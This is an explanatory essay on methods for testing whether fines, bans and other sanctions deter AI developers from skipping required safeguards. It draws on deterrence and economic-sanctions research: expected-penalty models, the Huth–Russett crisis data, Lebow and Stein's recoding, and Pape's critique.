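# Testing Whether Sanctions Deter Unsafe AI Development When Cases Are Few and Disputed

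## What it means for a sanction to deter

Governments have begun to set penalties for how companies build artificial intelligence (AI), including fines, lawsuits, product bans and trade restrictions. One purpose is deterrence, which means that a developer that expects to be penalized for skipping a safeguard should decide not to skip it. Scholars have asked for decades whether criminal punishment and military threats deter in this way.

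Deterrence is hard to test because an authority whose threat works never has to carry it out. The strategist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, noted that a trip-wire can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because "if the threat works the thing never goes off". If the threat of a fine made every developer comply, there would be no investigation or court file to study. Five years without a fine could mean that every developer feared the penalty, that none had wanted to break the rule, or that several broke it and nobody found out.

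### The terms

A *sanction* is a penalty that an authority imposes or threatens because of what an actor does. One example is a regulator's fine on a company that releases a model without a required safety test. The definition excludes a fall in the company's share price after the release, because no authority imposed it.

*Unsafe AI development* means training, testing or releasing an AI system without safeguards that a stated rule or standard requires. For example, if a law requires developers to protect a finished model's files, a company that leaves them on an open server is developing AI unsafely under that law, even if no one steals them. Each study has to name the rule it uses, because the same conduct can be illegal in one country and legal in another.

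Even when a rule is stated, it can be unclear what breaks it. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, dangles his feet from the bank, then stands up, then starts to wade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping advanced AI development early, expects a similar problem with AI. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines a proposal for the United States and China to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The essay points out that progress towards automated AI research comes in small increments, so a government would struggle to say which one crossed the line.

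*Deterrence* occurs when an actor refrains from an act because it fears the consequences. For example, a developer might delay a launch to finish its safety tests because it fears a fine. The difficulty is showing that fear was the reason. In *Perspectives on Deterrence*, the legal scholar Franklin Zimring (1971) imagines two men, Smith and Jones, who keep to a park path after passing a sign that threatens a $100 fine for walking on the grass. If neither had intended to walk on the grass, the sign deterred nobody. Zimring adds that, when studying how threats affect behaviour, only people who know of a threat count as its audience. A start-up that has never heard of a law may happen to comply with it, but fear of the law cannot be the reason.

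*Compellence* occurs when a threatened or imposed cost causes an actor to stop or reverse something it has already begun. If a regulator fines a company every day until it withdraws a model, and the company withdraws it because of the fines, the regulator has compelled it. Schelling, who coined the word, distinguished compellence from deterrence by timing and initiative. An actor trying to deter makes its threat and waits, ideally without ever having to act, while one trying to compel has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how far the other side must retreat. Often it also has to continue the punishment until the other side acts. Compellence therefore tends to produce documents, such as a dated order and a company's reply, that lawyers and journalists can write about. As a result, the public record is likely to contain more compellence than deterrence, even where lawmakers cared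 mostly about deterrence.

*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks the authority is to carry out the threatened sanction. If a government threatens to shut down the company whose models run its own tax office, the company may doubt the threat, since carrying it out would hurt the government too. *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010), a review of research on military threats, treats credibility under uncertainty as the opponent's estimate of the probability that a state prefers fighting to backing down. This is hard to estimate because a state has reason to say it would fight even if it wouldn't. Regulators have a similar reason to sound resolute.

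*General deterrence* occurs when the standing prospect of a sanction keeps actors from starting a forbidden act. For example, a developer may never plan an untested release because the law forbids it and the developer fears the penalty. *Immediate deterrence* occurs when an actor has already moved towards the forbidden act and a specific threat stops it from going further. For example, a developer may announce an untested release, then cancel it because the regulator threatens a fine.

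The distinction comes from the political scientist Patrick Morgan. In *General deterrence* (2009), he writes that general deterrence exists when at least one opponent would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, while the other maintains forces and gives warnings. Criminologists instead use the phrase to mean the effect of threatened punishment, as Nagin explains in *Deterrence*. They contrast it with "specific deterrence", the effect that being punished has on a person's later offending.

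Quackenbush notes that immediate deterrence is needed only when general deterrence has already failed. A researcher who collects only confrontations between regulators and developers therefore leaves out every success of general deterrence. The researcher also risks a selection effect, because whatever led a developer into a confrontation may also influence how it ends.

### Preventing and persuading

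A developer may refrain from unsafe AI development for reasons other than fear of a sanction, and two of these are easy to confuse with deterrence.

One reason a developer might not pursue unsafe AI development is that it cannot. If a government blocks the sale of advanced chips to a company, the company may be unable to train a large model. Deterrence requires a target that could go ahead but decides not to. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, notes that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, though officers dislike the idea. A company that cannot train the model without the chips is not in a position to cooperate or refuse. Zimring's examples of making crime physically harder are automatic locks on bank vaults and fire-alarm boxes placed out of the reach of five-year-olds.

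A government can also use chips as a sanction by threatening to cut off a developer's supply if it breaks a rule. The threat is a deterrent, and the developer may comply while it still has its chips. Once the cut-off is in force, it works at least partly by prevention. MIRI makes a related distinction between deterrence by punishment, where the actor would end up worse off even if the act succeeded, and deterrence by denial, where the actor expects the act to fail. Deterrence by denial includes a company that drops a project because it expects saboteurs to wreck it, but not a company whose data centre they have already wrecked.

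A developer may also hold back a model because it has changed its mind about the risk. It may study the model and conclude that releasing it would hurt people, with no penalty in view. In what Zimring calls simple deterrence, the actor weighs one offence against one penalty, and its sense of right and wrong stays the same. But punishment can also change that sense. People may come to think an act is wrong because institutions they respect punish it, or a penalty may just prompt them to think about the act for the first time, which the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes called "punishment as an eye-opener". A single lawsuit could therefore deter one developer and persuade another, and both would behave the same way.

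In principle, repealing the sanction would show which developers had complied only out of fear, because they should return to the conduct it had forbidden, while those that had come to believe in the danger should not. But Zimring observes that obedience can become a habit, as when a driver who once slowed down for fear of a ticket keeps to the same speed without thinking about it. Continued compliance after a repeal would therefore not prove that a developer had come to believe in the danger.

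### The basic condition

Economists reduce the choice to a comparison. Let *b* be the gain from the act, *p* the chance that the authority imposes the sanction and *S* the cost of the sanction to the actor. The actor refrains when

*p* × *S* > *b*

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) gives the simplest example of expected punishment, *p* × *S*, where *p* is the chance of being punished and *S* is the size of the sanction. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100. Stigler builds on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which set out the economic approach, and restates its formula for what an offence is worth to the offender: *p* × U(*b* − *S*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*b*). Here *b* is the gain from the offence and U is the value the actor places on a sum of money. If the actor values every dollar equally, this simplifies to *b* − *p* × *S*,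 and the actor expects to lose from the offence when *p* × *S* exceeds *b*.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model without the required tests, and it sees a one in ten chance of a sanction of size *S*. To deter the release, 0.1 × *S* must exceed $50 million, so *S* must exceed $500 million. Even a $300 million sanction would be too small, because its expected cost is $30 million, which leaves the developer with an expected net gain of $20 million. If the chance rose to one in two, any sanction above $100 million would be enough.

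The chance *p* combines the chance that the authority discovers the violation with the chance that it then decides to act. If the developer expects discovery one time in five, and action in half of those cases, *p* is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. *S* can also combine several losses. A ban that wipes out the $50 million gain counts for $50 million of the necessary $500 million, and a fine would have to make up the remaining $450 million.

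The condition also assumes that a developer that complies won't be punished. Schelling stressed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. Stigler makes a similar point about courts, where convicting innocent people encourages crime because obeying the law then does less to protect people from punishment. If a compliant developer still faces the sanction with probability *q*, complying lowers its expected penalty by (*p* − *q*) × *S*. With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.02, the sanction in the example has to exceed $625 million.

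The threshold also depends on attitudes to risk. A firm that fears a large loss more than it values an equal gain will refrain at a smaller *S*, and MIRI acknowledges that a cautious government might hold back from a dangerous AI project even when going ahead has the higher expected value. A large *b* can raise the threshold. MIRI doubts that threats of sabotage would deter a state that sees world dominance as the prize, since sabotage would probably only delay the project.

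A penalty can also deter small violations without deterring large ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, if a developer faces the same fine for skipping one required test or ten, it has little reason to run the other nine once it has decided to skip the first.

Deterrence depends on what the actor believes about *p* and *S*. Suppose a regulator would punish four violations in ten, costing the developer $200 million each time. The true expected cost of a violation is $80 million, enough to outweigh a $50 million gain. But a developer that puts the chance of punishment at one in ten expects a cost of only $20 million and goes ahead. An understaffed regulator that would catch one violation in fifty can still deter a developer that believes it would catch half.

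Enforcement figures alone therefore cannot settle whether a sanction deters. Researchers also need to find out what developers thought would happen to them. Criminologists dispute whether enforcement and perceived risk move together, and *Arrested Development* objects to policy theories that assume police activity changes people's perception of the risk. If that link is uncertain for street crime, researchers should not assume it holds for AI companies.

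### What the record holds

Two facts about each episode matter first: whether the developer faced a credible threat, and whether it broke the rule.

| | Developer violates the rule | Developer does not violate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible threat** | Deterrence failed. Well documented: investigations, lawsuits, press reports. | Deterrence may have worked, or the developer never wanted to violate. Nearly invisible. |
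| **No credible threat** | Nothing stood in the way. Documented if someone finds out and cares to report it. | The developer held back for other reasons, or had no occasion. Nearly invisible. |

The top right-hand cell contains every success of deterrence, but it also contains developers who never intended to do what the sanction forbids, just as Smith and Jones never intended to walk on the grass. The best documented cell is the top left, which contains only failures of deterrence.

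Counting only recorded violations can make an effective sanction look like a failure. Suppose two of ten developers who face a credible threat violate the rule, and five of ten who face no threat do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the threat prevented about three violations. But the public record would contain at most seven violations, two of them under threat, so someone relying on it would count two failures of deterrence and no successes.

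Real episodes also don't always fit the columns. Zimring describes a driver who slows from 90 to 70 miles an hour when the authorities post a limit of 65. He is still breaking the law, though the sign has made the road safer. A developer that runs three of five required tests, when it would otherwise have run none, has also responded to the rule, but would go in the "violates" column. Police patrols in Manhattan may push burglars into the Bronx. Similarly, a developer may move an untested release to a country with no rule against it, and a study of the first country alone would record a success.

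Evidence on AI is scarce for additional reasons. Laws written for the most capable systems are recent, and authorities need time to investigate and win in court before there is a completed sanction to study. Only a few companies train such systems. Five developers under a law for three years would yield fifteen developer-years of evidence, but not fifteen independent trials, because the companies watch one another and the same regulator.

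Secrecy further limits the evidence. A company that drops a risky plan may leave no trace beyond an internal memo. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a violation took place. MIRI notes that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that a foreign government relying on espionage is even less able to predict it. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, states had not visibly used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Export controls on chips work largely by prevention, so they provide little evidence about deterrence.

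Researchers have taken four approaches to thin or disputed records. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who studied military crises, favour writing coding rules that do not depend on the outcome, applying them to every qualifying episode and counting the successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reply that behaviour is a poor guide to intention, so each episode needs a close reading before anyone calls it a success, a failure or a case of deterrence at all. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that both pairs misread their evidence because crises result from the choices of the actors being studied, so a fair test must also account for challenges that were never made. Economists in Becker's tradition, and MIRI in its analysis of AI, use what an actor stands to gain and lose to predict whether it would refrain, even when there are hardly any cases to count.

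## Counting coded cases

Political scientists first judged economic sanctions by famous episodes, such as the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy and the American sanctions on Cuba, and mostly concluded that sanctions do not change a government's policy. But as Djankov and Su point out in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (2024), those episodes became famous because the sanctions failed. Few people write books about sanctions that work within weeks.

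Researchers who count coded cases try to avoid this problem by setting their rules first and then collecting every episode that qualifies. They need the successes as well as the failures. Suppose a researcher studies ten failed threats and finds that eight were vague. That would be no evidence against vague threats if eight of ten successful threats were vague too.

The best-known study of this kind, Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984), coded 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one country made military threats to protect another. Huth and Russett later revised the list to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 and defended it against critics in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990).

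### Which crises qualified

Each crisis on the list involves a challenger, a defender and the country they are arguing over, which Huth and Russett call the protégé. A crisis qualified only if the challenger made an observable threat to use force against the protégé, in words or by moving troops, and the defender answered with an observable threat to use force on the protégé's behalf. Huth and Russett left out crises in which fighting had killed more than about 200 people before the defender answered, because by then the defender was trying to compel the challenger to stop.

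Huth and Russett looked for candidate cases in existing collections of wars and disputes, studies of particular crises, the index of the *New York Times* and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They counted Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 because Britain answered it with a threat of its own. They left out Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 because Britain had made no overt deterrent threat beforehand, and the Soviet Union's dealings with Iran in 1979 because they found no overt Soviet threat.

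Huth and Russett then coded how each crisis ended. They counted deterrence as a success if the challenger neither attacked in force nor won substantial concessions by threatening to. The threshold for an attack in force was again about 200 deaths. When Syria sent forces into Jordan in 1970 despite Israeli threats, the death toll stayed below that threshold, so they coded the case as a success for Israel. They coded the 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia as a failure because Germany won its concessions at Munich by threatening to attack, even though there was no war.

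### Why they coded behaviour

These rules barely cover what leaders wanted. Patrick Morgan had proposed also requiring that the challenger's leaders held back mainly because of the threat. Huth and Russett set this requirement aside because nobody could definitively settle whether the threat was the main reason, though they said they were satisfied that the successes on their list met it.

Huth and Russett relied on behaviour mainly because a coder usually knows how the crisis ended. If the challenger backed down, the coder may be tempted to conclude that it was never serious and drop the case, which would remove successes from the list and leave the failures. Huth and Russett argued that anyone coding seriousness would need written rules that did not depend on the outcome, and would have to apply them to every case. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon agrees that their critics,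 Lebow and Stein, had no such rules when they reread the crises for intentions and accepted only ten.

Evidence about behaviour is also easier to find. Many governments have never opened the records that would show what their leaders intended, but other sources record troop movements. For example, Huth and Russett used British intelligence reports on where Soviet forces had moved to code the Soviet threat to Turkey in 1946.

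Lebow and Stein wanted to count a case only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve. Huth and Russett replied that this confuses an attempt to deter with the conditions that make an attempt succeed. A study that includes only resolute threats cannot test whether they work better than half-hearted ones. A study of AI regulators would have the same problem if it excluded every warning that the regulator did not seem to mean.

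Finally, other people can check and reuse the coding. The Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, holds Huth's *Replication data for: Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, and several teams have reanalysed the 58 crises.

In practice, Huth and Russett sometimes took intentions into account. Fearon notes that they consulted historians to separate bluffs from real plans to attack. They also dropped some cases when new evidence suggested that the supposed attacker had never meant to attack. They first read British naval movements in the Ethiopian crisis of 1935 as a deterrent bluff, but later decided that the navy was only protecting itself. They thought the one remaining verbal warning was too weak to count, so they dropped the case. That decision is hard to reconcile with their argument for including weak threats, but restoring Ethiopia as a failure would lower the success rate by only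 about one percentage point.

### What the count found

Deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 crises (59%). Some of the challengers in those 34 might have held back anyway, so the count is more useful for comparing crises, which was Huth and Russett's main aim.

They began with a condition much like the one for a developer weighing a fine. Let *p* be the challenger's estimate of the chance that the defender will fight. Let *W* be the value to the challenger of an attack that the defender resists, *G* the value of an attack that it does not resist, and *N* the value of not attacking. The challenger attacks when

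*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *G* > *N*

If *W* is −100, *G* is 50 and *N* is 0, the challenger attacks only if it thinks the chance of resistance is below one in three. Nobody can observe these values directly, so the researchers measured things that ought to affect them. A stronger defender should lower *W*, and a defender that trades heavily with the protégé should seem more likely to fight, which raises *p*.

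*A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) lists the measures in the revised data. The immediate military balance compares the ground troops each side could deploy at once. The short-term balance compares standing forces and trained reserves, and the long-term balance adds industry and population. Other measures record whether the defender had nuclear weapons, whether it was allied with the protégé, how much the two traded, and what share of the protégé's arms imports came from the defender. The data also cover the defender's conduct in earlier crises and in the current one.

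Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, found that threats succeeded more often when the defender had enough forces to deny the challenger a quick victory. Defenders also did better when they matched the challenger's military preparations without exceeding them, and when they negotiated firmly but left room for a deal. Huth found no statistically significant effect from the long-term military balance or nuclear weapons.

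Huth's statistical model correctly classified 84% of the crises. Guessing "success" every time would have been right in 59% of them, so the model's measures added a good deal. But he fitted the model to the same crises it classified, which is easier than predicting new ones.

Simple rates show some of these patterns without a model. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, lists the 19 crises in which the short-term balance favoured the defender more than average. Deterrence succeeded in 16 of them, compared with 18 of the other 39. When a major power defended against a minor one, it succeeded in 18 of 20 crises, compared with 16 of the remaining 38. (Fearon gives the remainder as 34, but 58 less 20 is 38.)

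Fearon also casts doubt on the result for nuclear weapons. Only 15 of the 58 crises had a nuclear-armed defender, so there was little information for estimating their effect in Huth's model. In crises after the Second World War, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 cases and defenders without them in 2 of 9. Fearon thinks challengers avoided provoking nuclear powers over anything those powers clearly cared about, so he does not conclude that nuclear threats frightened the challengers.

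Because the data are available, other researchers can test whether the findings depend on the statistical method. Signorino and Tarar built a model in which the challenger anticipates the defender's response, and applied it to the same 58 crises.

| Factor | Huth and Russett (1984), 54 crises | Huth (1988), 58 crises | Signorino and Tarar (2006), same 58 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's forces near the scene | More success | More success | Challenger less willing to fight |
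| Defender's overall or long-term strength | No clear effect | No clear effect | Challenger more willing to fight |
| Defender has nuclear weapons | No clear effect | No clear effect | Challenger less willing to fight |
| Trade between defender and protégé | More success | No clear effect | Defender more willing to fight |
| Alliance between defender and protégé | No clear effect | No clear effect | Both more willing to fight |

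All three analyses find an advantage in having forces near the scene. Their other findings change with the list of cases or the method, and the last two analyses differ even though they use the same crises. Signorino and Tarar's model fits better than Huth's, matching the challenger's decision in more than 96% of crises, but it estimates 21 coefficients from 58 cases, and a model that flexible can fit chance patterns in the data. The count of 34 successes is therefore more reliable than any explanation of why they occurred.

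### The same method in economic sanctions

Researchers on economic sanctions have many more cases to count. Most are attempts at compellence, because governments usually impose sanctions to change something that is already happening. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* similarly lists cases of military compellence between 1918 and 2001.

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the most widely used early collection of economic sanctions cases. They give each case one mark from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing the sanctions achieved its goal, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiply the two marks and count a score of 9 or more out of 16 as a success. A case in which the target partly complied (3) and the sanctions contributed substantially (3) scores 9 and counts as a success, while one in which the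 target complied fully (4) but the sanctions contributed little (2) scores 8 and counts as a failure.

The second mark requires someone to judge why the target gave way, a question Huth and Russett had tried to avoid. Here the compilers make that judgement, and the political scientist Robert Pape later rejected most of the successes they identified. The compilers' 2007 edition counts 70 successes in 204 episodes, or 34%. Djankov and Su report that studies using the 1990 edition put the success rate between a quarter and a third.

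The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which cover 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, also include threats that never led to sanctions. Coders judge whether the target gave way, the sender gave up or the two sides settled, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began. Researchers can therefore calculate separate success rates for threats and for imposed sanctions.

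That distinction matters if the most effective threats never lead to sanctions. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, find signs of this in the decades before 1970, when large countries were slightly less likely to have sanctions in place against much smaller ones. They suspect that a threat from a large country was often enough, so only disputes between more equal countries ended in sanctions. If so, a list of imposed sanctions would omit the threats that worked.

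Felbermayr and colleagues use the largest collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Its compilers sort finished cases into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement and failure, relying on public documents and official announcements from the sender, the government that imposed the sanctions. The sender therefore has a large influence on whether its sanctions are coded as successful. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about announcements that end sanctions after many years, because the sender's aims may have changed.

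The success rate also depends on whether a researcher counts unfinished cases. Defending human rights was one of the sender's stated aims in 455 of the cases. About 40% of these ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, while in the other 40% the sanctions were still in place. The success rate is therefore about 40% across all 455 cases, but about 67% across the finished ones.

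Neither figure is obviously right. Counting unfinished cases in the total treats them as failures, though some may yet succeed. Leaving them out gives too much weight to sanctions that ended quickly. The sanctions from the 2010s that had ended by the fourth release had lasted only 2.7 years on average, while the stubborn disputes were still running. The problem is worst for recent cases, since 95% of sanctions begun in the 2020s were still in place.

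Whether a sanction counts as a success can depend on who judges the outcome. Djankov and Su compared human-rights sanctions between 1993 and 2022 with an independent index of civil liberties in the target countries, and concluded that such sanctions tend to fail. But governments impose these sanctions on countries where abuses are bad or getting worse, so low scores do not show that the sanctions had no effect. Still, a sender may announce success after winning the release of a few prisoners, which would hardly change a national index.

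### Compromise as an outcome

Many disputes end with each side getting part of what it wanted. Under Huth and Russett's rules, a coder must decide whether the concessions were substantial enough to make the case a failure. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) added compromise as a middle outcome between success and failure. It also tightened the criteria for identifying an immediate deterrent threat and compiled a new list of crises between 1895 and 1985.

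Danilovic found that compromise, the extra category, was the only outcome strongly linked to the balance of power. A study with two outcomes would have had to count each compromise as a success or a failure, which could have hidden the link. She also found that alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier studies had suggested.

The way compromises are coded can also change a success rate substantially. Suppose regulators threaten 20 developers that plan to release models without required tests. Eight developers then run all the tests, six run some of them and six run none. The success rate is 40% if only full compliance counts and 70% if partial compliance counts too. Reporting all three counts lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

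### What a count of AI cases would need

Researchers studying AI sanctions along these lines would start by writing a public rule for selecting and classifying episodes, before looking up how any of them ended. The rule might include an episode if a developer has announced or begun preparing something that a named law forbids, and an authority then publicly threatens a sanction before the developer goes ahead. It could count the outcome as a success if the developer has not gone ahead a year later, a compromise if it has gone ahead with some of the missing safeguards, and a failure if it has gone ahead with none. Episodes less than a year old would need a separate category.

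The researchers would then need a full list of episodes. News reports alone would over-represent large companies and dramatic disputes, so the researchers would also have to search regulators' registers, court records and company filings in every country the study covers. They would publish their reasons for leaving out borderline episodes, as Huth and Russett did for the Falklands. Two people could code each episode separately and report how often they disagreed.

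The last requirement is to report the success rate with its denominator. "Six of ten threats succeeded, with four more pending" is much more informative than "regulators have won several important victories". The rate also needs a comparison. Huth and Russett left out crises in which the defender made no threat, so we cannot tell from their 59% whether challengers would have attacked more often if nobody had threatened them. An AI study could make that comparison by also listing developers that planned a forbidden act and received no threat.

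## Reading each case closely

In 1958 Communist China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, and the United States sent warships to help defend it. China never invaded. Bruce Russett coded the crisis as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke coded it as a failure. Richard Ned Lebow left it out because he did not think it was acute enough. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, use the crisis to show how hard it is to work out the effects of different rules for choosing cases.

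Lebow and Janice Gross Stein went further and questioned whether such lists could test deterrence. In their view, a count is only as reliable as the historical judgement behind each entry. A success rate of 59% is weak evidence for deterrence if many of the challengers counted as deterred never meant to attack or, as HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) adds, lacked the means or the resolve.

### Ten cases out of 67

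Lebow and Stein accepted Huth and Russett's definition of deterrence but disagreed about which crises fitted it.

In their 1990 article *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein coded three of the 54 crises on the 1984 list twice, which made 57 cases. Further cases from Huth and Russett's 1988 work brought the total to 67. According to Fearon, Lebow and Stein kept only ten as real deterrence encounters and found at most two successes among them.

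Fearon's figures for the cases they discarded are less consistent. He gives a total of 53, but keeping ten of 67 would mean discarding 57. He also writes that they discarded 43 because they thought these cases lacked persuasive evidence that the challenger meant to attack, a credible effort by the defender to stop it, or both. They set several others aside because there was too little evidence to code them.

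Lebow and Stein originally counted three successes, one of which came from dividing the Munich crisis of 1938 into two cases. They later treated Munich as a single failure, which left two successes: Egypt's attempt to deter an Israeli attack on Syria in May 1967 and American pressure on Turkey over Cyprus in 1964. Israel attacked Syria in June 1967, so the Egyptian success lasted only weeks at best. Lebow and Stein concluded that successes of this kind "tend to be uncommon, partial, and tenuous".

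| Crisis | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Failure | At first one success and one failure, later a single failure |
| Soviet Union and Turkey, 1946 | A deterrence case, because Soviet words and troop movements amounted to a threat | Not a deterrence case, because nothing showed that the Soviet Union planned to attack |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | A deterrence case | Not a deterrence case, because Iraq was probably bluffing |
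| Turkey and Cyprus, 1964 | Outside the definition | Success |
| Syria and Jordan, 1970 | Success for Israeli deterrence | Successful compellence by Israel and the United States |

The Jordanian case shows that how a case is coded can depend on when the coder thinks an attack began. Huth and Russett thought the Syrian advance was too limited to count as an attack. Lebow and Stein thought Syria was already attacking and that the United States and Israel had forced it to stop. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a model from a small public trial after a regulator's warning, one researcher could record that the regulator deterred a full release, and another could record that it compelled the developer to end a release already under way.

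### What counted as evidence of intent

Huth and Russett required fairly modest evidence that a challenger was serious. At least one of the leaders shaping its policy had to be recommending or considering force, and this had to show in official statements or in actions such as troop movements.

Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, which may include frightening a neighbour into negotiating, reassuring an ally, impressing voters or protecting themselves against an attack. They therefore wanted "multiple streams of evidence interpreted in context". Fearon finds them rather vague about what this means, but they seem to have relied most on government documents and on their own reconstruction of what was plausible. They coded the cases themselves, had their students code them independently, and met with the students to resolve differences.

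Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over western New Guinea shows how a close reading can change the way a case is coded. President Sukarno threatened to take the territory by force, but the chief of the general staff, General Nasution, warned that his forces could not invade before the middle of 1962 because they needed time to prepare and absorb new equipment. The two countries settled the dispute before Indonesia's military leaders thought they could invade. A coder who relied on Sukarno's speeches might wrongly conclude that the Netherlands' defenders had stopped an invasion.

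The Turkish case is harder to settle. Huth and Russett had evidence of Soviet troop movements in 1946, but Lebow and Stein cited the historian Anthony De Luca, who saw the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic and gave evidence that the Turkish government did too. Huth and Russett replied that Turkish and American opinions of Soviet intentions had no bearing on whether there had been a threat. Both points can be correct. Soviet troops may have moved in a threatening way without orders to attack, in which case there was a threat but perhaps no attack to deter.

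A study of AI developers would have the same difficulty interpreting outward signs. A company that announces a release date and rents extra computing power may be about to release its model, but it may also be trying to attract investors or find out how the regulator will react. If the release never happens, the announcement alone cannot show that the regulator prevented it.

On the other hand, a researcher can ask for too much evidence of intent. Fearon points out that an attack is costly, so a state usually tries threats and bargaining first. It may draw up war plans only after learning that the other side will not give way. If a defender's warning persuades it to settle for less before then, historians will find no war plan in the archives, even though the warning worked. Fearon thinks Lebow and Stein sometimes overlooked this by counting a success only if the challenger would otherwise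 have attacked at once. Similarly, a developer might ask a regulator for an exemption from a required test, receive a stern warning and run the test. Its files would contain no plan to break the rule, because it gave up before making one.

### Why they thought threats fail

Lebow and Stein gave a psychological explanation for the many failures. Leaders often challenge another state because they are in trouble, for example because they may lose power at home if they do nothing. A leader who badly needs a challenge to succeed wants to believe that it will, and may ignore or explain away evidence that the other side will fight. Psychologists call this a motivated bias, and it may cause even a clear and credible threat to fail.

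Lebow describes deterrence as inherently flawed, not just badly applied by governments. The critique he developed with Stein has political, psychological and practical parts. If Lebow and Stein are right, regulators might have the least influence when they need it most. Suppose a company will run out of money unless it releases a model this month. Its managers may persuade themselves that the regulator is bluffing, and a larger fine would do little to change their minds.

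Egypt between 1956 and 1967 is a possible counterexample. Lieberman (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, notes that President Nasser did not act during this period, despite serious pressure to confront Israel or lose his claim to lead the Arab world. Lieberman argues that Lebow and Stein missed this because they studied the wars of 1967, 1969–70 and 1973, in which deterrence failed. The case suggests that a leader under heavy domestic pressure can still be deterred by a threat, but it does not show how often this happens.

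The recoding itself only weakly supports the psychological account. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases with strong evidence that the challenger was serious, and those challengers were the hardest to stop. Huth and Russett thought this selection was reasonable for studying whether strong motives distort leaders' judgement, but unsuitable for a general test of deterrence. Fearon explains the low success rate in a similar way, without relying on psychological bias.

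### Cyprus in 1964

Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between its Greek majority and its Turkish minority. Fighting broke out between the two communities in December 1963, and by early June 1964 Turkey was preparing to land troops on the island. A landing could have started a war between Turkey and Greece, both members of NATO.

On 5 June President Lyndon Johnson sent the Turkish prime minister, Ismet Inonu, a blunt letter saying that Turkey could not use American-supplied weapons for the invasion. He also warned that NATO allies might not feel obliged to protect Turkey if the invasion drew in the Soviet Union. Inonu called off the landing. In August Turkish aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot positions, but Turkey did not invade until 1974.

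Lebow and Stein counted this case as a success for the United States, and Fearon describes it as the only robust success in their review of some ninety years of disputes. Huth and Russett replied that it fell outside the definition because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than to use force. Excluding it would leave Lebow and Stein with no robust successes.

Johnson's letter makes the boundary less clear than this reply suggests. Losing NATO's protection would have weakened Turkey militarily, even though nobody was proposing to attack it. Fearon adds that the theory does not require a military threat. It depends on how much the target expects to lose, and Huth and Russett left out economic threats to keep their research manageable. Cyprus may be more relevant to a study of sanctions than many of the crises Huth and Russett did include, because a government threatened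 to withdraw something valuable and the target stopped before carrying out its plan.

The doubts that Lebow and Stein raised about other cases can also be raised about this one. The sources they listed include the memoirs of George Ball, a senior American diplomat, books by the Greek politician Andreas Papandreou and the Turkish Cypriot leader Rauf Denktash, and a doctoral thesis on Turkish decision-making, but no Turkish cabinet papers. Some historians suspect that Inonu was reluctant to invade and told the American ambassador about the plan because he expected Washington to object. If so, Johnson's letter gave him an excuse not to invade, which was what he already preferred.

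### Pape and the economic sanctions cases

Robert Pape started a similar dispute about economic sanctions with *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). The 1990 edition of Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's collection listed 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape reread the 40 and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to military force, used directly or indirectly. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions, and another six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions. He thought the last three were too unclear to classify. His reading reduced the success rate from about 35% to about 4%.

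Pape counted a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and no other explanation for this was more convincing. The last requirement explains much of his disagreement with Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who credited sanctions that contributed substantially to an outcome alongside other pressures. Suppose a developer cancels a release after a regulator threatens a fine and an internal test reveals a serious fault. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's method could count this as a success, but Pape would reject it if the fault was the more convincing explanation.

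In *The Sanctions Glass* (1998), Kimberly Elliott replied that Pape had asked a narrower question. He wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped governments achieve their goals, often in combination with other measures. She also disputed his reading of individual cases. The disagreement was therefore partly about history and partly about what it means for sanctions to "work", which no new document could settle.

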